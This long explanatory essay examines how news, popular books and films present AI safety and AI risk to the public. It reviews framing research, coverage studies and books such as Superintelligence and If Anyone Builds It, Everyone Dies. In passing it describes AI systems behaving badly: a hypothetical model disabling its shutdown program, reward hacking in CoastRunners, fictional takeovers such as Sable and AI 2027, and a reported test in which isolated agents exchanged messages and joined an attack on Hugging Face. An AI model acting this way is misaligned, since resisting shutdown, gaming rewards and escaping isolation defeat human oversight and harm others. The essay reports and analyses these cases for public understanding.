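# Science journalism and public writing on AI safety: what they tell non-specialists, whose voices they carry and what effect they have

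## What does a general reader need from reporting on AI safety?

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or loss of human control. A typical task is to test, before a company releases a new model, whether it will help a user make a dangerous virus. Few people outside the field read the research. Most learn about it from news reports, popular books, essays, films and public talks.

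Three terms recur throughout this writing. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. If a shop trains a customer-service chatbot to earn high satisfaction ratings, the chatbot may learn to flatter customers and promise refunds that never come. It is then misaligned, even though its ratings rise, because the shop wanted it to solve complaints. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The example usually given is an AI system that is more capable than its builders, takes control of vital infrastructure and can't be switched off. Present harms are the damage AI already does, as when police arrest the wrong person because face-recognition software matched the wrong photograph.

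Much of the public argument is about how much attention existential risk deserves compared with present harms. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that such warnings draw money and regulators' time away from problems people have now, such as the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who largely side with the critics, describe the debate as polarised. A reader unaware of this dispute can easily mistake one side's article for the view of the whole field.

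### Four kinds of writing

In a hypothetical case, a company announces that in a laboratory test its newest model disabled the program meant to shut it down.

A science journalist checks the announcement by asking how many times the company ran the test, in how many runs the behaviour occurred and what instructions the model had. The journalist then calls researchers who had no part in the work. A technology or business reporter covers the company instead, including whether the launch will slip and what investors and rivals will do. A columnist argues for a conclusion, perhaps that the company should stop or that the whole announcement is marketing. A popular science book may spend a chapter on how training could produce such behaviour, usually to support a larger thesis.

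All four are respectable, but they look much alike on a phone screen, and only the science journalist's job is to find out whether the claim holds up. AI stories often go to the business desk instead. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a survey of research by Nielsen, then director of Oxford's Reuters Institute, cites a finding that Canadian media cover AI more as business than as science and technology. Nielsen concludes that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value.

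### How coverage directs attention

The amount of coverage also influences which issues people think important, as distinct from what they think about them. This effect is called agenda-setting, and the standard early test of it is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, and asked each to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they collected news from the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all the town's political news, and sorted the items into 15 categories. The correlation between the prominence of issues in the main news items and in the voters' answers was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

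McCombs and Shaw did not claim that so high a correlation proved their case. They compared the town as a whole with the media as a whole, so they could not show that any one voter took priorities from the news. Their published breakdown also covers only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a very high correlation is easier to get with so few. The correlation could also have arisen because editors were following their readers, though McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely in Chapel Hill, since none of the nine outlets was based there and five were national.

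Their sorting of the news is an example of content analysis, which *An Overview of Content Analysis* (Stemler, 2001) describes as a replicable way of compressing many words into fewer categories by explicit coding rules. In Chapel Hill, a television story counted as "major" if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was among the first three in the broadcast. Such rules allow a second person to get the same count. Most figures about how the press covers AI come from the same method. A tally of positive and negative statements, for example, gives each the same weight, even though a headline may stay with readers longer than ten careful paragraphs below it.

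That warning about tallies comes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*, which also gives the best-known definition of framing. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would certainly save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people. When Kahneman and Tversky instead said that 400 people would die under it, 22 per cent chose it.

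Articles about the model that disabled its shutdown program could all be factually correct and still point to different remedies. Framing the event as a product defect suggests a repair and perhaps a refund. Framing it as loss of control suggests halting development, and framing it as publicity-seeking suggests ignoring the company. Entman cautions, however, that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it, because they bring their own beliefs.

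### Filling gaps and answering questions

Writers on AI also have to decide what they think their readers lack. In the deficit model of science communication, experts pass knowledge down to a public that lacks it. In the dialogue model, the public also questions, objects and contributes, and experts are supposed to learn from the exchange. Britain's Royal Society took roughly the deficit view in a 1985 report, which treated public ignorance of science as a threat to a society that depends on science. In 2000 a House of Lords committee abandoned that view and called for dialogue.

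The sociologist Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, criticises the older model for using gaps in the public's knowledge to explain why people oppose a technology. He accepts that the public has such gaps, as scientists do. In the 1970s, experts on nuclear power defined its risk as deaths from the radiation that plants routinely release. They found this risk smaller than that of driving a car, and concluded that opponents had misunderstood the science. But the calculation left out legitimate worries about long-lived waste, uranium mining, weapons and civil liberties, which a better grasp of radiation doses would not have answered. Wynne finds the same reasoning in the 1990s, when surveys suggested that more than 30 per cent of Europeans thought only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes, and scientific institutions took this to explain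 the opposition to modified crops.

In *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*, Trench doubts that dialogue has replaced the deficit model. In Ireland, protests against trials of modified crops led to an official recommendation for a "national conversation on biotechnology". The recommendation was forgotten once the protests subsided, and in 2004 the government closed its website for public debate on the subject. Trench also suspects that some "dialogue" is a way of finding out how to persuade people better. He still defends plain one-way explanation where it is appropriate, and he adds a third model, participation, in which members of the public help to set the agenda and argue among themselves as well as with experts.

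Trench's position seems right for AI. A news article is mostly one-way, and readers need someone to explain what a safety test measures. They also have questions that explaining the technology won't settle, such as who decided to build the system and who is responsible when it fails. A reporter who responds to worries about job losses by explaining how a neural network works repeats the nuclear experts' mistake.

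### Why the subject is hard to report

For most scientific subjects, a reporter can wait for a journal paper, read it and call an independent expert. This routine becomes difficult at an early step when the subject is AI safety.

Many of the best-informed people work for the companies whose products are in question. They know how a model behaved in training because they trained it, and their pay depends on its success. Readers can't simply discount for this bias, because it can run in either direction. A company has a reason to play down a danger in something it sells. But Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of AI beyond human control also serves the companies, because it wins them attention and makes the technology look powerful enough to justify a high valuation. These motives don't show that a given warning is false, but they give reporters reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend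 on the company's word.

Such evidence is often slow to arrive. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commonly publish safety results in their own documents when they launch a product, before any peer review. The company may have chosen the tests, run them and written them up itself. An outside expert with a day to comment can judge whether the method sounds reasonable but can seldom repeat the experiment in that time.

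The largest claims are about the future. Analysts usually calculate a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, and they have records to work from for car accidents but not for human extinction. Bareis and colleagues hold that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Reporters can still compare some of a forecast's premises, such as how fast AI capabilities will keep growing, with current data.

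Experts also disagree about the risks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured computer scientists alive, have signed public warnings, while other scholars call the idea of uncontrollable AI scientifically unfounded. An article that quotes one person from each side is formally fair, but it leaves out how many researchers hold each view and what evidence would change anyone's mind.

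### The literature behind the headlines

A conscientious reporter might look beyond quotations to the peer-reviewed literature. Bareis and colleagues searched that literature on 27 September 2024 using Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications. They looked for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" in combination with AI and got 233 results. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers for closer study. They then excluded 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each of these papers.

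The papers disagree about what counts as AI. Some define it by its performance against humans in games and tests. Others define it by sentience, and one predicts that machines will develop motives as they become aware of their own mortality. Another starts from the rights a system might violate instead of a definition, an approach that could cover robotic cleaners. The term "artificial general intelligence", roughly a system that equals or surpasses people across most mental tasks, appears constantly, and Bareis and colleagues judge it badly defined throughout.

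Dates and probabilities vary just as much. Several papers cite an expert survey that gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061, a figure already old for this field. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another put the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years at 5 per cent. These estimates are for different events, since a machine could match human abilities without disempowering anybody. Bareis and colleagues complain that such figures make guesswork look precise. They also found that almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. One exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity undercut the prediction of runaway growth. A reporter would need to compare his argument, too, with the models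 of the past two years.

The review's description of a scattered literature is persuasive, but its conclusion that these futures are "wishful worries", rather than plausible paths that policymakers must put first, goes further than the evidence. Weak arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small. The sample is also odd, because much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, in books, blogs and other writing. Bareis and colleagues concede that critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere, and the same may well be true of the better technical work on the other side. Peer review also missed a small error. The review links the AI breakthrough at the board game Go to Aleph Alpha, a German company, when the program was AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind.

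Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a short notice from the University of Fribourg, where Bareis works, lists a "complete lack of interdisciplinarity" in the sample among the paper's results. The paper itself describes interdisciplinary perspectives as scarce and discusses a few exceptions. A reporter in a hurry might read only the notice and miss the difference.

People who take existential risk seriously also admit that the literature is disorganised. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute to review how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, describes a field with no consolidated overview of how researchers have modelled those risks. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, likewise describe a literature that has grown considerably over two decades with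 little research on the field itself. A reporter who writes that "studies show" AI will or will not escape human control therefore implies a settled body of work that neither side believes it has.

### What a good article lets the reader judge

A reader of the story about the shutdown test should learn what the company found, in terms that another person could check. The phrase "AI refuses to die" frames the result without reporting the finding that "the model disabled the program in 7 of 100 runs." The reader should also learn who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the data.

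Readers need to know the conditions as much as the number. The same behaviour means something different if the engineers had told the model to finish its task at all costs. Readers also need to know whether the behaviour occurred in a simulation or in a product that people use.

Finally, readers need to know what is disputed and why. One critic may say that the test was badly built, which a better test could settle. Another may accept the result but deny that it predicts anything about future systems. That is a disagreement over premises, which the article can name. A third may accept all of it and still think that regulators should deal with wrongful arrests first. That is a judgement about priorities, and readers are as entitled to a view on it as the engineers are. A reporter can cover all of this in five or six sentences, so a tight word limit is not a good reason to leave it out.

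## How have popular books and essays explained AI risk?

A news report can say that a model disabled its shutdown program, but it seldom has room to explain why a system trained to be helpful would do so. Since 2014 several authors have written books that try to explain it, and others have responded with books arguing that readers should worry about something else.

### From *Superintelligence* to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

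*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) set the terms that many later writers use. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would follow if people built a machine that far outperformed human minds in almost every field. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not necessarily make a machine kinder. He also argues that machines with very different goals would find the same steps useful, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. In his best-known illustration, an AI that runs a factory has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible and, without malice, converts the Earth into paperclips.

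Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is dense and full of qualifications, and he warns in the preface that many of its points are probably wrong. It still became a bestseller. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter without mentioning these caveats, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, argues in *Human Compatible* that engineers define success in the wrong way. They give a machine a fixed objective and build it to pursue that objective as well as it can. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. He would instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

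A calculation in the book shows why a robot that is unsure what its owner wants does better to let her switch it off. The robot is deciding whether to book her a hotel room, which it estimates could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books without asking, the average result is +10. If it lets her stop the booking, she will do so in the 40 per cent of cases where the value is negative. In the other 60 per cent the average value is +30, so the average result is 0.6 × 30, or +18. That advantage shrinks if she often misjudges her own interests, and it vanishes once the robot is certain that it knows what she wants.

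In *The Alignment Problem*, Christian (2020) reports on researchers and their work, and treats present and future harms as the same kind of mistake. One of his examples is a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients to predict which of them were likely to die. It learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because doctors rushed asthmatic patients into intensive care, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in serious danger. Readers can learn something about alignment from this example without having to imagine a superintelligence.

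Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained AI risk through a story with specific dates, *AI 2027*, which they published online in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to speed up research on the next. In the autumn of 2027, its staff find evidence that their best model is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can monitor, though only a handful of people end up in control of them. Several of the authors thought a later date more likely than not, so the title suggests more confidence than they had. Vice-President J. D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. Dates are useful because they let readers check a forecast against events, but each added detail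 also makes a story more vivid and less probable, and few readers correct for that.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives no date for the disaster but treats it as nearly certain. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit organisation, and Soares is its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their argument clearly. They argue that engineers do not write a modern AI line by line, but arrange billions of numbers and let an automatic process adjust them until the system performs well. Engineers therefore understand those numbers about as well as parents understand their baby's DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system trained to succeed will behave as if it wants things, in the limited sense that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. In their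 view, engineers can't choose what a superintelligent system will want, and it will have little use for people. Three chapters then describe a fictional AI named Sable that takes over the world. The book proposes a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence everywhere.

The book made the *New York Times* best-seller lists for hardcover non-fiction and for combined print and e-books. The *Guardian* reviewed it as its book of the day, while a *New York Times* review compared it to a Scientology manual.

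### Books that dispute the emphasis or the claims

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, compare the public debate about "AI" to an argument about whether "vehicles" are safe in a world with no separate words for bicycles and rockets. The two Princeton computer scientists are most critical of software that claims to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime or succeed in a job. In one study they describe, 160 teams of researchers received thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 families and tried to predict how the children would be doing at 15. The best models did barely better than a simple formula using four facts. On existential risk, they argue for defences such as better computer security against people who misuse AI, because they doubt that anyone can keep capable models from those people for long.

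In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, call "AI" a marketing term. They describe a chatbot as a machine that extrudes text, producing likely sequences of words for which the reader supplies the meaning. To them, people who promise salvation by AI and people who predict doom are advertising the same product. They give readers good practical advice, which is to ask what task a company is automating, how anyone measured the results and who gains. But describing how a program produces text doesn't settle what it can do. If a program finds a real flaw in a bank's software by predicting words, a thief can still use that flaw.

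Vallor (2024), in *The AI Mirror*, compares today's AI systems to mirrors because they reflect what people have already written and done, including their prejudices, but have no minds. She worries about how AI changes the way people see themselves. A 2026 Prospect essay on the extinction debate quotes her view that AI "threatens us from within our humanity", because it invites people to see themselves as faulty machines in need of a better model. The comparison explains well why a hiring program trained on past decisions repeats past discrimination, but it is less helpful for understanding a program that sends emails and runs code, because a mirror does not act.

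Hao (2025), in *Empire of AI*, reports mainly on the company rather than the technology. Drawing on about 300 interviews, she tells the history of OpenAI from the inside, including the board's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman in November 2023. She also visits workers in Kenya, who read descriptions of sexual abuse for low pay so that OpenAI could build a filter, and Chileans who fought a planned data centre over its demand for water. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took other people's land and labour in the name of progress, and so focuses on who owns the technology and who is harmed by it. She writes little about whether anyone can control a more capable model, but she covers the Kenyan workers, whom Bostrom does not mention.

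Most of these writers complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study of the case that sceptics make in the popular media, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell making the same complaint. In *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies that both dangers could be real and that proving one does not disprove the other. He is right logically, but the sceptics have a better claim about priorities. That claim depends on whether concern about one danger actually reduces concern about the other, which researchers can measure.

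### Three pictures of one failure

Russell uses the story of King Midas to explain how a system could come to pursue a goal that its makers never intended, Christian uses a video game, and Yudkowsky and Soares use ice cream.

Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and a god granted the wish literally, so his food turned to gold too. The story shows that a powerful servant can ruin its master by obeying him, and that he may notice too late to take the order back. It misleads by making the problem look like careless wording. Nobody gives a modern chatbot its aims in a single sentence. Engineers train it on vast amounts of text and then on people's ratings of its answers, and it can usually tell that a man who asks for gold doesn't want his food turned to gold. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar objection to Bostrom's paperclip example, arguing that a machine with enough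 judgement to seize the world's resources ought to have enough to see that nobody wanted this. Bostrom answers that understanding what people want is different from aiming at it. A fraudster, for example, understands his victim's wishes very well. This is a good answer, but it places the problem in how training forms a system's aims, which the Midas story doesn't cover, rather than in the wording of the wish.

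Christian uses a real example from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. They rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would mean winning the race. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, hitting the targets, crashing and catching fire. It scored more than human players did without ever finishing the course. Readers can watch the video and see at once that a program can score well without doing what its designers wanted. But the example is more reassuring than it should be, because the failure was harmless and obvious, and the researchers only needed to change the reward. It doesn't show readers that a failure can also look like good work.

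Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to explain how training could give an AI drives its makers didn't intend. Evolution favoured ancestors who survived and had children. Sugar and fat were scarce, so a taste for them helped, and people still have that taste now that ice cream is plentiful and eating it can shorten their lives. Similarly, training might reward an AI for being helpful but leave it with drives that merely happened to produce helpful behaviour at the time. Alexander retells their book's next example, about a chatbot called Mink whose makers reward it for keeping users in conversation. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight all day. In a more complicated version, it prefers artificial partners and doesn't need people at all. In another, it prefers certain strings of nonsense, because they trigger its sense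 of a good conversation more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids trigger pleasure in humans.

Unlike Midas and the boat, the ice cream example shows that training can go wrong even when the target is good. Several different drives can produce the same good behaviour during training, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. But the comparison misleads because nobody was in charge of evolution. As Kraus notes, no engineer could pause it, check how things were going, try out clever tests and make changes. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts a model's numbers, to an animal breeder, who looks at each generation and chooses which animals to breed. AI models also learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about what people want, whereas early humans had no idea of spreading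 genes and so could not aim at it. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, concedes in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the comparison with evolution is of limited value.

The breeding analogy also has a gap. A breeder can watch a dog in the kind of home where it will live, but nobody can safely watch how an AI behaves when it really has the power to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more than the ice cream example alone would support. They argue that some flaws will stay hidden until an AI has thought for a long time or has built other AIs, and they write that the situation would be different if all flaws were visible early and easy to fix. Experiments are needed to find out how many flaws testing can catch, and how early. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith challenges another step in the argument, the one from strange motives to danger, by asking whether an AI needs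 human-like motives to be safe at all.

### What specialists made of the book

Reviewers who work on AI safety or write about it professionally shared more of the authors' worries than their verdicts on the book suggest. Alexander puts the risk of catastrophe below 25 per cent, far from the authors' view, but would still recommend the book to ordinary readers as an introduction. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should be a wake-up call but calls it a chore to read. Kraus finds the case vivid and intriguing but unproven, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would manage to seize power, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

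The most damaging review, Collier's *More Was Possible*, came from someone who also takes superintelligence seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier says this argument needs a "fast takeoff", in which AI leaps from below human ability to far above it in a short time. If AI improves step by step, she argues, engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and will have more than one try. Yet by her count, the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction. She also finds the evidence one-sided. The book cites "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as a sign of how alien AI can be, but doesn't mention that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. She notes that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions by 2008, when he expected people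 to build AI by quite different methods.

Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her essay, said his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. His colleague Harms defends that position at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials stand for the book's title). Harms points out that Sable, the AI in the book's story, can't improve itself much until people have already lost control, and says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way deliberately. He compares humanity's one try to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers learn a great deal from earlier space flights, but everyone dies if the one mission that matters fails.

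Harms is right that even if progress is slow, nobody gets a second chance with the first AI able to take over. But slow progress does give people practice, as he admits, and whether extinction is nearly certain or merely possible depends on how much that practice helps. The philosopher William MacAskill raises this point in a comment on Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's defenders say that current safety work is relevant but insufficient. He asks how they can be so confident that all of it together, including work that future AI systems will help with, won't be enough. He gives 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a risk that is high but not extremely high, and he wants many partial measures at once. The reviewers have the stronger argument. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify drastic action, but Yudkowsky and Soares defend a much stronger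 claim and don't establish it.

Few reviewers liked the Sable story. Alexander objects that the plot depends on an invented technique that suddenly makes the AI much more intelligent, and so assumes the leap that other researchers doubt. He prefers the less dramatic plot of *AI 2027*, in which companies gradually hand over control because it is profitable, though he co-wrote it and so is not a neutral judge. Kraus finds the humans in the Sable story harder to believe than the AI. Sable's makers do no real safety testing even though it can solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, and nobody suspects an AI when it starts a plague that lasts for years.

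Collier and Harms also disagree about the book's proposed remedy, which is to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier says that mainstream safety organisations think such policies can't work and would wreck the world economy if they did. Harms answers that eight such chips cost over $200,000, that few people have them at home, and that everyone could keep using the chatbots they already have.

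Some of the dispute came from misreading. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, took MacAskill's short review to mean that MacAskill was broadly content with the way things were going. After a long exchange with another researcher, printed under his reply, Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident. The two sides seem to agree that AI companies are behaving recklessly and that governments should keep track of large stocks of chips. Bensinger complained, fairly, that most readers of the review would never have guessed this.

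### A critique that dated quickly

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attacks both the book and *AI 2027*. El Louadi teaches at a management school in Tunis and posted the paper in November, while it was under review. He says both works depend on a chain of events that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 and Bostrom elaborated, in which a machine improves itself, becomes superintelligent and proves lethally misaligned. He finds no example of any of these steps in the record from 2023 to 2025. He thinks the thesis distracts the public from the power that a few companies have gathered.

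He misdescribes both works as predicting near-certain doom within ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date, and people survive in one of the endings of *AI 2027*. His charts are also weaker evidence than they look. One shows AI improving smoothly, but he calculated the line instead of plotting measured performance. He took the growth in computing power and used a known formula to work out how far errors should have fallen, so the line would have been smooth however the models performed. Another chart compares rapidly rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but gains on any exam shrink as scores approach full marks.

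Several of El Louadi's factual claims were out of date within a year. He wrote that humans control every stage of AI development. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post, it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These are the company's own figures, the second is based on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. El Louadi also found no sign of AI systems acting on their own initiative. *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on a security test at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an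 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

His central claim has held up better. Nobody has shown a machine that repeatedly redesigns itself without human help, and no misaligned AI has set out to kill people. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the data "fundamentally" refute the mechanism. His table of risks also lists "300M+ jobs at risk" under observed harms, although that figure is a forecast.

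### Film, video and the use of length

Films and online videos bring these arguments to people who don't read the books. Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020), on Netflix from 2021, follows Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who found that commercial face-analysis software often failed on darker-skinned women. In *The AI Doc* (2026), the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, puts his fears to the heads of AI companies and their critics. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours turned *AI 2027* into a video of about half an hour for its YouTube channel, AI in Context, in July 2025. It drew millions of views within months, though the count doesn't show how many people watched to the end. The video conveys the scenario's plot and speed but very little of the forecasting behind it.

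Books have room for arguments that don't fit in a headline, such as Russell's hotel booking calculation, which takes about a page. They also have room for objections, and Russell gives a chapter to them. Yudkowsky and Soares instead put many of their replies to critics on a website, so the book itself has three chapters about Sable but almost nothing on how fast AI might improve. Bostrom admits in one sentence that he is probably wrong in many places.

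Many people know a book only by its title and what the press repeats. Alexander considers whether a book is mainly "a ritual object used to power a media blitz", which leaves about a paragraph in the public mind. MacAskill worries about the content of that paragraph. In his comment on Bensinger's reply, he describes a conversation with someone rich enough to double the charitable money going to AI safety. The conversation failed because this person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI and thought the idea absurd. MacAskill suspects that an earlier *Time* article by Yudkowsky was a large part of the reason.

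Yudkowsky's longest popular work, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, is a novel-length piece of fan fiction that he wrote to teach clear thinking. Alexander says that hundreds of thousands of people have read it, and that he still meets MIT students who publicly credit their advisers for their interest in AI safety but privately admit that it came from the fan fiction.

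## What does news coverage of AI risk contain?

People who haven't read these books get much of their picture of AI from the news, and people in the field have long complained about the coverage. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "sensationalised crap". Nielsen says several technologists have privately described it to him as relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects to an "AI panic", in which some journalists give extinction too much attention and present harms too little. Nielsen himself thinks the coverage is mostly too kind to the industry. These descriptions can't all fit the average article, and several teams have tried to find out which are accurate by counting what articles contain.

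### Good news about business

Older studies mostly support Nielsen. In 2023 Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of how the media present AI. Nielsen reports that they found a strong increase in coverage, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". A 2018 British study found that nearly 60 per cent of the articles it examined were about an industry product, initiative or announcement.

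Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed the research two years later and also found mostly positive portrayals with an economic focus, though he saw critical and ethical views becoming more prominent as more people used AI. Most of the studies that Brause and colleagues reviewed must have used news from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Coverage that is positive on average can also contain a good deal of worry. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis by Fast and Horvitz, who found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for better healthcare, in 30 years of *New York Times* coverage of AI.

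### A cautious year at three American newspapers

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) report finding little hype in newspaper coverage of AI. They studied 208 articles that mentioned AI in the headline or first paragraph, published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated.

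Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. That lead for benefits, which looks like a milder version of the older finding, depends on the *Journal*, a newspaper for business readers. The *Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and benefits dominated in 58 of those and costs in 27. In the other two papers together, costs dominated in 50 articles and benefits in 37.

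The problems the articles raised were rarely dramatic. Just over half of the articles mentioned that AI didn't work well enough, and about a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Writers rarely used the word "superintelligence", and usually did so to criticise it. Nine articles in ten focused on the present.

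Vicsek and colleagues call something hype only if writers use hype language, such as talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and the amount of coverage is rising. Few articles contained such language, and those that did often confined it to a sentence or two connected to someone with a stake in the product. More articles expressed disappointment, like a *New York Times* piece about the failed ambitions of IBM's Watson system. Coverage had also fallen since a peak in 2019, although it was still well above the level of the early 2010s. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI was not in a hype phase in these newspapers that year.

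Articles were more likely to emphasise benefits when reporters cited people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, usually its developers or sellers. Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of the 52 articles that cited only such people, 46 per cent of those that also cited others, and 12 per cent of those that cited nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that the choice of source produced the tone. The choice of story may explain both, since reporters call the manufacturer about a product launch and the lawyer about a wrongful arrest. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, costs dominated in 38 per cent at *The New York Times* and 7 per cent at the *Journal*.

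Coverage can be cautious in tone and still misjudge the future. The sample ended five months before the release of ChatGPT, so articles from the spring of 2022 that told readers to lower their expectations may have described the products of the day fairly, but they were a poor guide to the following year.

### Which dangers make the news

The largest count of AI risks in the news comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched for English-language articles published online between January 2022 and October 2024, and retrieved 42,853 of them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise every harmful effect. This gave them 16,312 articles from 27 countries. The percentages below are shares of those articles, and one article can count towards several kinds of risk.

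| Kind of risk | Typical content | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, unstable markets, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Breaches of privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment, help with building weapons | 8.3% |
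| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Roughly one in fourteen articles about harm from AI mentioned an existential risk. These made up less than 3 per cent of all 42,853 articles, so what Weiss-Blatt found in some newsrooms was not typical of this sample. The complaint about killer robots is also poorly supported, at least in Germany. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from AI articles in six German print publications and found more pictures of people than of robots.

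Allaham and colleagues go further and conclude that news coverage appears to focus more on tangible, present risks than on the dangers of superintelligence. Their categories don't quite support this, because they group harms by subject, not by when they might happen. The societal group includes jobs that AI might take one day and financial systems that might become too complicated for anyone to control. The 7.2 per cent figure also isn't the share of articles about AI safety, because the study counts help with building a biological weapon, a central worry in that field, as content safety.

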